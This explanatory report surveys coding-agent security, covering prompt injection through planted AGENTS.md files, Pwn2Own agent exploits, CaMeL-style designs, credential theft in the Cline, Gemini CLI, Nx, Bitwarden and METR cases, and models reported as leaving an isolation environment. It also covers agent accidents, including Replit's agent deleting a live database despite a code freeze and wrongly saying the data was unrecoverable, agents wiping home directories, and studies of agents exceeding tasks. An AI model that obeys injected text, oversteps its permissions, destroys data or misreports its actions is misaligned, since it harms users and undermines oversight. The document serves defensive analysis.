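In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, a post by rulestack on a developers' site, puts the figure for Claude Code at about half. Forever also found that about half its customers had started a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and it counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions there. These numbers come from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and its customers may not be typical. The attack works because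 the agent program treats an instruction file as the project owner's wishes based on its name and location, and a browser can put a stranger's file in the same place.

Forever argues that a patch cannot simply remove the problem, since agents are meant to load instruction files. That seems too strong, because an agent program could refuse to load instructions from the Downloads folder or ask before using a new file, although either change would make it less convenient. Until programs add such protections, *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) advises developers never to start an agent in a folder they do not control and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

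Earlier in 2026, NVIDIA had found a less direct version of the attack, in which a malicious library could plant an AGENTS.md file that redirected Codex. NVIDIA acknowledged that an attacker who controls a library can already run code on the computer. The Downloads attack is more worrying because the attacker starts with only a text file. Software outside both the model and the agent program stopped the Downloads attack, so the case offers some support for runtime boundaries, though only Forever has given a first-hand account.

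### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Pwn2Own is a contest that pays security researchers to exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used products. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and runs the contest, added a coding agent category for the Berlin event of May 14–16, 2026, with Codex, Claude Code and Cursor as the targets. The prize for the first successful attack on each product was $40,000 for Codex, $40,000 for Claude Code and $30,000 for Cursor.

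The rules required contestants to cross a security boundary, which meant running code of their choice and acting outside the agent's intended sandbox and permissions. Each product ran in its default configuration, including the default settings for any sandbox and isolation features. The rules excluded MCP servers that did not come with the product, as well as attacks that merely used the product as intended. Contestants had up to three attempts of ten minutes each.

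The results below come from daily reports by the organiser Dustin Childs. The first is *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026), and the other two cover the second and third days. A "collision" is an attack that worked on stage but used a flaw that the vendor already knew about or that somebody had already reported or used.

| Agent | Attacks with new flaws | Collisions | Failed attempts | Prize money |
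|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 3 | 0 | $60,000 |

A further collision in the category involved Claude Desktop, a separate Anthropic program.

The table is a poor guide to which agent is safest. Each target attracted only a few attempts, and a random draw set the order, so a team could lose credit for a flaw because another team went first. Claude Code had no new flaws by the contest's count, but contestants still compromised it three times. In one of those cases, Anthropic already knew of the flaw. Users are exposed to a known flaw until they install a fix.

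The details remained confidential after the contest so that vendors could fix the flaws. Childs identified one of the Codex flaws only by its class, a failure to neutralise special character sequences that another program interprets as controls. *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by a researcher at Trend Micro, the Zero Day Initiative's parent company, who took part in the disclosures, finds similar causes in all three agents. The agents rely on older developer tools with powerful features that become dangerous when an agent uses them, and they ask users to accept risks that users may not be able to judge.

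These results complicate the case for runtime boundaries, because contestants got past the agents' default protections in all three products. An attacker might not need to mislead the model, since a bug in how the agent program handles a file could be enough. Better model training would not help with such a bug. Vendors can fix it once they know about it, whereas nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

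The Zero Day Initiative brought the category back, with the same kind of rule, for its October 2026 contest in Ireland. Contestants broke into Codex and other products on the first day, according to *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database* (Antipov, 2026). They found 98 new flaws across all categories, which also included phones and printers, according to *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026).

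### The best case for training the model

A runtime boundary cannot stop a misled agent from weakening a security check in a file the task allows it to edit. A model that ignores the injected instruction prevents both that change and any later harm, including harm through tools the sandbox does not cover. Training models to ignore such instructions also protects developers who never set up a sandbox, and it does not interrupt them with questions.

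There is good evidence that training helps. Anthropic reported that none of 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 in coding tests succeeded, and that Mythos 5 achieved a record benchmark result. Independent tests also found some resistance. Codex and Claude Code blocked several of Fu and colleagues' attacks when the text contained an openly suspicious command or file path. Even in 2025, Rehberger found that models often refused to follow instructions hidden in invisible characters.

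Attackers can adapt, however. When Fu and colleagues rewrote the blocked instructions as general debugging advice, several of them worked again. Their attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. Rehberger had an 80% success rate against Claude Code's auto mode. The AI Now Institute got both Codex and Claude Code to run an attacker's code by scattering text through a library they were supposed to check for security problems.

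Defences outside the model's training have the same difficulty. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety rules). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, the success rate was more than 90% against most of the 12.

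Anthropic's result of zero and Fu and colleagues' 58.7% don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and attacks differed. The experiment with identical text suggests one reason for such gaps. A model could score very well on a test that puts its instructions in documents, even if it readily obeys instructions in error messages.

Stronger warnings in the prompt did not solve this. Fu and colleagues found that general security warnings had little effect. Explicit rules against particular operations stopped many attacks but also made agents refuse much legitimate work. The Stack reports that in GitHub's own tests of Copilot in 2025, the researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model but could still trick it reliably. He expected that better models might eventually need fewer user confirmations. Models have improved a lot since then, but more recent attacks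 suggest that dropping other protections would still be risky.

### What a small failure rate means over many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the other attempts turn out, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
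|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A model that resists 99.9% of attempts would probably fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who posts malicious text in many public repositories could easily make that many.

None of Anthropic's 200 coding attempts succeeded, but if they were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success within 46 attempts. The true rate could also be far lower, but 200 attempts are too few to establish that.

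Real attempts are seldom independent. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached about 79% after eight attempts, but it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts at the hard ones added little. A formula that assumes independence can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger from an attacker who keeps repeating similar attacks.

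The average success rate across all attacks can also underestimate the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure will have better chances on later attempts. And if many developers use the same model in the same way, a text that works on one developer's agent may work on most of the others. The average is then a poor guide to what happens after somebody finds an effective text.

A boundary that blocks the action does not depend on these odds. If an agent has no access to a credentials file, repeated injections cannot make it read the file unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the boundary. Pwn2Own showed that such flaws exist, but finding one is a different task from rewording an injection until it works.

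### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Some researchers have tried to stop the attack at the reading stage by changing how the agent is built. The best-known design is CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, who described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading the results of the previous ones. CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written:

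1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls needed to fulfil it.
2. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted material, such as emails or web pages, and extracts the values the program needs. It cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a security policy before each tool call.

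Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a colleague's email address in some meeting notes and send that person a document. The program for this task contains one search and one email. Text hidden in the notes cannot add a step that deletes files, because the model that reads the notes does not write the program. The text might still supply a false address. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a suitable policy can block the message or require the user's approval.

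The design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the plan or send data where the policy forbids it. This holds even if the text completely misleads the quarantined model, because the guarantee relies on the interpreter and the policy rather than a model's judgement. A malicious web page can still lead the model to extract false information or write a false summary. If the plan has two branches, untrusted text may also influence which one the program takes. The protection also depends on a well-written policy.

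On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee, while a system without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Some policies require asking the user questions, so approval fatigue could return.

Other designs apply parts of the same idea. Fu and colleagues mention FIDES, which labels data by its trustworthiness and restricts what an agent can do with it, and Progent, which lets developers program limits on each tool. Rashidi describes the Open Agent Passport, a similar system that checks every tool call against a fixed policy. In its authors' tests, a strict policy reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. They assumed that the attacker could not compromise the system enforcing the policy. A similar assumption failed when Copilot could edit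 its own settings.

The main coding agents do not appear to work like CaMeL. In both Codex and Claude Code, command output returns to the model that chooses the next action. Claude Code partly separates fetched web pages by processing them outside the main conversation's context. This reduces how much third-party text reaches the main model, but the result still returns to that model and can influence its next action.

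Debugging is hard to fit into a fixed plan because an agent has to read the code and see the error before it can choose which file to change, and a stranger may have influenced both. The guarantee no longer holds if the planning model sees the error message, but without the message the model may be unable to find the bug. Fu and colleagues make the same point about feedback from running software, which an agent needs to do its job.

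The approach suits narrower jobs whose steps are known in advance. For example, an agent that sorts incoming bug reports could read each one with a quarantined model and be allowed only to apply one of a few labels. An attacker could get a report mislabelled, but could not make the agent run a command.

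## How do credentials within an agent's reach spread a compromise?

Most access tokens work for anyone who holds a copy. A thief can use one from another computer long after the agent has finished its task, and cleaning the first machine does not stop the token from working. The token's scope determines which actions the thief can take, and its lifetime determines how long the token stays valid. A stolen publishing or cloud token can cause harm far beyond the developer's computer. In the Cursor breach, the attacker started with a supplier's exposed key and went through several other credentials to reach the extension cache.

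The service that accepts a token also enforces its scope, so a narrow scope still holds even if an attacker controls the agent.

Agents come across credentials in ordinary work. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* gives the example of an agent connecting a program to an outside service. The agent opens the project's secrets file to learn the key's name, and the key itself enters the prompt. The model may then copy it into code that the developer publishes. Docker cites the security firm GitGuardian, which found that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. Agents may not account for the whole difference, since people who use them may also work on projects with more keys to leak.

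### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installs. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how an outsider published a version of its command-line program on npm. In December 2025, Cline set up an automated GitHub job in which Claude Code sorted incoming issues, which are users' public bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude Code could run shell commands while handling it. Cline later acknowledged that this amounted to giving every GitHub user shell access.

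Cline had limited the triage job's GitHub token so that it could read the repository and write to issues but not change code. It had overlooked the cache, a store of files that speeds up later builds, which the triage job shared with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who misled the triage agent could leave altered files in the cache. When the nightly job loaded them, the attacker's code would run in the job that held the tokens for publishing on npm, Open VSX and Microsoft's extension marketplace.

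The nightly tokens were also as powerful as the ones for normal releases. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the two extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

The flaw stayed open for seven weeks, and the stolen token outlived it:

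- December 21, 2025: Cline added the triage agent.
- January 1, 2026: Khan reported the flaw privately. He tried three more times over the following weeks and got no substantive reply.
- January 31 to February 3: nightly jobs failed in a way that suggested someone had tampered with the cache.
- February 9: Khan published the flaw. Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the mistake went unnoticed.
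- February 10: an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working npm and Open VSX credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every token.
- February 17: someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0. Cline replaced it about eight hours later.

The new version contained one change, an instruction to also install the agent OpenClaw. Cline compared the files and found the program itself identical to the previous release. It reported no malicious code and no access to user data. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites the security firm StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The harm was small because of what the attacker chose to publish. The attacker could have used the same token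 to publish a program that stole passwords.

The use of a stolen publishing token is established, but the prompt injection is a well-supported inference. Many accounts say the attack began with a manipulated issue, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Khan thinks somebody did tamper with the cache, perhaps using a tool he had published himself. He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker used it. Neither he nor Cline has identified an issue that carried the instructions. The injection would have been feasible, since Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected text in every one of Khan's tests on a copy of the repository.

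Cline has since removed the triage agent and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced its stored npm token with trusted publishing, where npm accepts releases from a named GitHub workflow and issues a temporary credential for each one. This leaves no permanent token to steal. After revoking a credential, Cline now tests that same credential to confirm it no longer works.

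### From a Gemini CLI issue to a Google Cloud project

Google also used an agent to sort the public issues on its Gemini CLI repository. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report from Pillar Security, shows how an issue posted there could have led to control of a Google Cloud project. Google fixed the vulnerability before the report appeared in August 2026.

The triage job already had the kind of short-lived credential that Cline adopted after its breach. Workload Identity Federation lets Google Cloud grant a running job temporary access after GitHub confirms the job's identity. While the job ran, a file on the machine held what it needed to obtain that access, including a token that GitHub stopped accepting when the job ended.

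The workflow's settings were supposed to restrict the agent to reading files and printing text. Lisichkin first tried to make the agent print the credential file into the public log, and recovered about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long. He then found that the agent could run any command. The settings listed the permitted tools under an old name that Gemini CLI no longer read, and because the job also ran without approval prompts, Gemini CLI allowed everything. Google had strengthened these lists after an earlier critical flaw, which Lisichkin described in *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026), but the fix did not cover workflows that still used the old name.

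An attacker who could run commands could send the credential file to another computer and prolong the job while using the credential. The credential's short lifetime gave little protection because the attacker had some control over when it ended.

The credential's scope then let anyone with access to the triage job reach the rest of the project. The job acted as a service account, an identity meant for software. Google's setup script had allowed that account to obtain tokens for every other service account in the project, though the job didn't need to act as any of them. One of those accounts had the Editor role, which allows changes to most of a project's resources.

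Lisichkin reproduced the chain in a copy of the workflow, where he relaxed the agent's system instructions so that the model would reliably attempt the command. A member of Google's vulnerability reward programme confirmed that the real project had the excessive permission. The test shows that the tool list and the cloud permissions failed, but not how often the original agent would have attempted the command.

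Google said the project was a sandbox created only for triage automation, so an attacker would have found little of value there. But the script came with Google's official package for running Gemini CLI on GitHub, and other organisations may have run it in projects that held more valuable material. Google has limited the permission the script grants to a single service account and hidden the credential file from the agent. Projects set up with the old script would keep the broad permission until somebody removes it.

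### Nx: malware that used the agents it found

In August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about 6 million weekly installs. The attack is known as "s1ngularity", after the repositories where the stolen data appeared. According to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), an account by the company behind Nx, the first theft was of an npm token and did not involve an agent. A workflow that checked pull request titles could be made to run text in a title as a command, and the workflow's token could write to the repository. The attacker used that token to start an altered publishing job, which exposed the npm token. GitHub had made read-only workflow tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023, but the Nx repository was older and had kept the previous setting.

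The malicious Nx packages were available for four hours. On each computer, they gathered tokens and other secrets and posted them to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. They also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If they found one, they started it with its approval prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might hold secrets. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* describes this as likely one of the first documented cases of malware using AI coding agents this way. It differs from prompt injection because the malware was already running with the developer's permissions and gave the agent instructions directly.

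#### How often the agents complied

GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found that the malware targeted agents on 366 systems and that 95 of them (26%) produced the requested list. GitGuardian suggests that many agents refused, and some responded that the request looked like an attempt to collect credentials.

Only some of the other 74% were refusals. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by another security firm, Wiz, examined a sample of the leaked data and found several reasons for failure. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini a smaller share. Some agents had no working login or had run out of credit. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini CLI failed because it could read only the workspace by default. This limit still applied even though the malware had turned off the approval prompts. In many other cases, the agent searched only the Nx package's folder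 and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

The refusals also depended on wording. The attacker tried three versions of the request within hours, and Wiz saw more refusals when the request mentioned penetration testing. An attacker with more time could probably have found a version that the models of 2025 seldom refused.

The malware's ordinary code did most of the damage, and the agents added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the 20,000 files taken with the agents' help. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the repositories the malware created, about half of them still valid. Most of the theft would have happened even if the model had refused every request.

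#### What the stolen tokens opened

GitHub quickly took down the public repositories, but more than 24 hours later almost 90% of the GitHub tokens leaked in them were still valid, according to Wiz. Almost 80% were still valid the following evening, and the share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Most of the large organisations that Wiz contacted had not known that the attack affected them.

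Meanwhile, attackers used the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. The first theft had yielded a little over 1,100 valid secrets, so the number grew about tenfold in two days.

At one company, the theft of a single developer's token led to the loss of production systems. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the case, which its subsidiary Mandiant investigated. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, and the plugin fetched a malicious update that stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used the company's GitHub account to obtain a service account's credentials.

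That service account could start automated jobs that the company's AWS cloud trusted. As in the Gemini case, the jobs received temporary credentials and needed no stored key. But the role attached to those credentials could create new roles, so the attackers created one with full administrator rights. They went from a stolen token to control of the cloud in less than 72 hours. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private code public. The company noticed on the third day and removed the attackers.

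### Bitwarden: malware that took the agents' settings

On April 22, 2026, an attacker published a fake version of the Bitwarden password manager's command-line program on npm. Bitwarden (2026) says the package was available from 5:57 to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time and that its investigation found no evidence that anyone accessed users' stored passwords. According to a reply on the company's forum, the package was downloaded 334 times, a small share of the program's usual weekly downloads, which Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* puts at more than 70,000.

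Palas (2026) analysed the package for the security firm JFrog in *TeamPCP Campaign Spreads to npm via a Hijacked Bitwarden CLI* and found that it searched for GitHub, npm and SSH credentials and for keys to the major cloud services. It also searched the files where coding agents keep their settings, whereas the Nx malware had asked the agents themselves to search for secrets. *Bitwarden CLI Hijacked on npm*, a StepSecurity report by Likhith (2026), lists the coding agents Claude Code, Kiro, Cursor, Codex and Aider among the package's targets.

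An agent's settings can include the key to its AI model and the tokens it uses to log in to outside tools through MCP. A thief who copies these credentials can use them without persuading a model of anything, so the agent's training offers no protection. How much the thief can do depends on the permissions the owner gave each credential. A token that can only read one project's bug reports is much less useful to a thief than one that can change every project in the company.

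The sources disagree about how the attacker published the package. StepSecurity reports that the attacker took over an engineer's GitHub account, created a new branch of the code and released the package from it through Bitwarden's own trusted publishing arrangement. Trend Micro says the attacker used stolen npm tokens, and Sophos names a compromised component of the build pipeline. In its statement, Bitwarden connects the attack to a wider campaign against the security firm Checkmarx but does not settle how the package was published.

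According to StepSecurity, npm accepted releases from any branch of Bitwarden's repository without requiring approval. If its account is right, the case shows a limit of trusted publishing, the fix that both Nx and Cline adopted. Trusted publishing removes the permanent token, but someone who can run the right workflow can still request a temporary one. Nx had foreseen this problem and, since its own breach, has required a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

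### METR's stolen model key

METR is a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models. METR (2026) reports that in March an attacker stole its key to an AI company's public models and used it for three weeks. The attacker used credits that would have cost about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that METR did not lose this sum, because the company had given it the credits free of charge.

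A METR researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server and managed them through a web dashboard. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the dashboard, meaning that an AI wrote it with little human review. It was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently turned off that requirement, and the site was open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for words associated with AI agents.

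The attacker then asked an agent for its key, and the agent revealed it. The dashboard treated the attacker as the agent's user, so the attacker didn't need to hide an instruction in a file. The attacker also installed an SSH key to keep access to the server.

METR did not notice for three weeks, partly because large and erratic use is normal for an organisation that runs evaluations. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests the AI company had rejected for exceeding its limits. There was no bill to attract attention, and the AI company offered no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

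The key gave access only to models that anyone could pay to use. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, but this researcher had no access to those. If METR had used one key for everything, the attacker could have had access to unreleased models for three weeks. This danger is realistic because a second group that probed METR's systems in May may have been looking for access to such models.

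METR revoked the key and the researcher's access, and wiped the researcher's laptop. It has since tightened its rules on using METR credentials on personal machines, required a security review before researchers put applications online, and added spending alerts to keys where it can.

### How narrower grants would have changed the outcome

In each case, the credential allowed more than the work required. The last column of the table gives a grant that would have been enough. The Bitwarden row is based on StepSecurity's account.

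| Case | Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Sufficient grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | npm token in the nightly job | Every release of the command-line program | Until revoked; it survived the first attempt by eight days | A token for a separate nightly package |
| Gemini CLI | Google Cloud access for the triage job | Every service account in the project | While the job ran | One service account with only the rights that triage needs |
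| Nx, publisher | npm token | Releases of Nx packages | Until revoked | A temporary credential for each release, after a person approves it |
| Nx, victims | Developers' GitHub tokens | Often many private repositories | Most lasted for days after the leak | A token for the repositories in use, with an early expiry date |
| UNC6426's victim | AWS role for automated deployment | Could create administrators | Temporary, but renewable | Permission to update existing systems only |
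| Bitwarden | Right to publish through GitHub | Any branch, without approval | Issued for each release | One protected branch, with approval |
| METR | Model key | All public models, without a spending limit | Until revoked; the attacker had three weeks | A key for one project, with a spending limit and an expiry date |

Giving a credential a short lifetime works best against an attacker who steals it and uses it later. Whoever published the false Cline release seems to have obtained the token at least a week earlier, and a credential that expired with the nightly job would have been useless by then. A short lifetime does much less against an attacker who is inside the job while the credential is valid, as in the Gemini case, or who can request a new one, as UNC6426 did. In both cases, a narrower scope would have kept the attacker from going further, however long the credential lasted.

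Narrow grants take work, because somebody has to decide in advance what each job needs and update the grant when the job changes. Some services also make them hard to obtain. The two extension marketplaces could not limit Cline's tokens to a single extension, and METR's supplier could not cap spending on METR's key. To work around the marketplaces' limit, Khan advised Cline to publish its nightly versions from a separate account, so that the nightly job's token could not be used to change the version most people install.

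## What damage have agents done without an attacker?

Coding agents have also destroyed data when nobody was attacking them. Runtime boundaries are relevant to these accidents too, because they limit what an agent can do whatever the cause. An agent without the password to a company's live database cannot delete it, whether an attacker's text misled the model, the model made a mistake, or it chose the deletion as a way to finish its task. Training a model to resist prompt injection addresses only the first of these causes.

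Accidents make up most of the publicly reported harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) covers reports about all kinds of AI agents, with coding agents the largest group. In 72 of the incidents it examines, an agent's action caused real harm. Of these, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injections.

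Attacks probably make up a larger share of incidents than these figures suggest. People notice when their files disappear, but they may never find out that an agent leaked their password. The count also includes only cases where the agent itself took the harmful action, which leaves out cases such as the fake Claude Code extension.

Wang and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test left an environment meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A boundary may therefore have to contain the agent itself.

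### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build and publish apps by instructing an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using it to build an app. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the loss included 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

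Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated the instruction many times, eleven of them in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the prompt, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent also used the same database as the live app, which SaaStr had not realised. When some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the live data.

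The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. He recovered the data anyway, and Fortune (2025) reports that he did so by hand. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. This lack of access could explain the wrong answer without any intent to deceive.

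Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduces, and wrote that it "should never be possible". The company separated the two databases, and according to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database while the published app has its own. Replit also added a mode that lets users plan with the agent without changing anything, though SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze.

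#### Testing the explanation

Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database could have caused the loss. They built a small project in which running the tests wiped the production records, and a control version in which the tests used a temporary database. Both were under a code freeze. Five models from 2026 wiped the records in about half of their sessions with the shared database and in none of 15 control sessions.

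The rebuilt version is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but weaker evidence about Lemkin's case, because its agent destroyed the data by running tests, while SaaStr describes commands that followed empty queries. When the researchers ran Codex and Claude Code on the same task, three times each and with approval prompts off, both stopped to ask for permission and neither deleted anything. This doesn't show that the commercial products are safer, because the same two models had wiped the records in only one of six sessions in the researchers' own agent program.

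Restating the rule in the user's message did little in the wider experiment, which covered accidents that the models had already repeated several times. Harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions. A warning after every tool output that named both the danger and its consequence worked better. It cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate for the other models was as high as 62%. Somebody also has to know about the danger in advance to write such a warning, and a person who knew that the tests wiped the live database could change the tests instead.

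### A deleted home directory, December 2025

On December 8, 2025, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had deleted a Mac's home directory, which holds nearly all of a user's files. LovesWorkin had asked the agent to clean up an old project. The agent wrote a deletion command that listed three project folders and then the home directory. Claude later read the log and identified the mistake, and Willison (2025) preserves its explanation.

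The fullest account comes from Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents. The user lost documents, application data and the keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. Without the keychain, Claude Code could no longer log in. Docker says the data could not be recovered because the drive had already cleared it. Docker discusses at length the option that turns off Claude Code's approval prompts, but does not say whether this user had chosen it.

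Approval prompts were on in a similar case two months earlier. Docker describes a report by the developer Mike Wolak, whose copy of Claude Code began deleting files from the root of the file system on a Linux machine. The operating system refused thousands of the deletions because those files belonged to the system, but everything Wolak's account owned was deleted. The boundary between user accounts worked as designed, but it doesn't protect a user's own files from an agent running under the same account.

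Other users have reported the same kind of mistake with other products and newer models. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd reports that a Cursor user without backups lost personal documents in August 2025. The reply on Cursor's forum recommended running the agent unattended only in an isolated environment. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes an accident with Claude Code and the 2026 model Fable 5, in which misplaced quotation marks made a command for clearing a cache delete more than the cache.

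### The AWS Cost Explorer outage, December 2025

The third case is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let the company's agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire says the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, who described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention.

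Amazon rejected this description in a public statement. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. The disruption was limited to one of AWS's 39 regions and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend. No customer contacted the company about it. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

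The Financial Times reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon said the claim that it affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But Amazon does not say in its statement whether Kiro deleted it, and outsiders cannot check. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the reported deletion and failed, but their result is weak evidence either way because the public accounts omit what led up to the deletion.

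The disagreement matters more for Kiro's reputation than for runtime boundaries. A role with too many permissions is a runtime boundary set too wide, so Amazon's own explanation supports giving agents narrower permissions. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems, the live systems that customers use.

### A review of 290 reports

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent programs, most often Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. About 70% came from GitHub issue pages, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and the US vulnerability database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

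They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They counted 158 reports of confirmed harm, 49 of a demonstrated attack and 83 of a weakness with no demonstrated effect.

Among the first two groups, 44% of cases involved unwanted writes to files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. In 42% of cases, the harm went beyond the project folder. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, so an agent's own summary is a poor way to discover an accident.

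Across all 290 reports, the researchers found the following causes on the model's side, some of which overlap:

- in 130 reports the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted. In 50 of these it understood the task but went beyond it;
- in 38 it ignored an explicit instruction;
- in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the prompt when the agent program shortened a long session. A better model cannot follow an instruction that it no longer receives;
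- in 21, or about 7%, it followed an injected prompt.

The collection probably favours dramatic losses and products whose users report problems in public.

YoloFS is a file system designed to reduce such losses. It keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them, and takes snapshots that the agent can restore. In a test of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and asked the user fewer questions. Undoing changes does not help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS has to block that kind of access beforehand.

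### How often agents exceed the task

A controlled test can measure how often agents overstep, which accident reports cannot. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless requests and checked whether they did more than the user had asked. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some production passwords. An agent that deletes the passwords along with the junk has completed the task but exceeded its authority.

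The full benchmark has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Software recorded every command and file change and applied fixed rules to decide whether the agent had overstepped. Manual relabelling of 50 runs showed that the rules had missed no violations, but that about a quarter of the runs they had flagged were acceptable. All of these false alarms came from one type of scenario.

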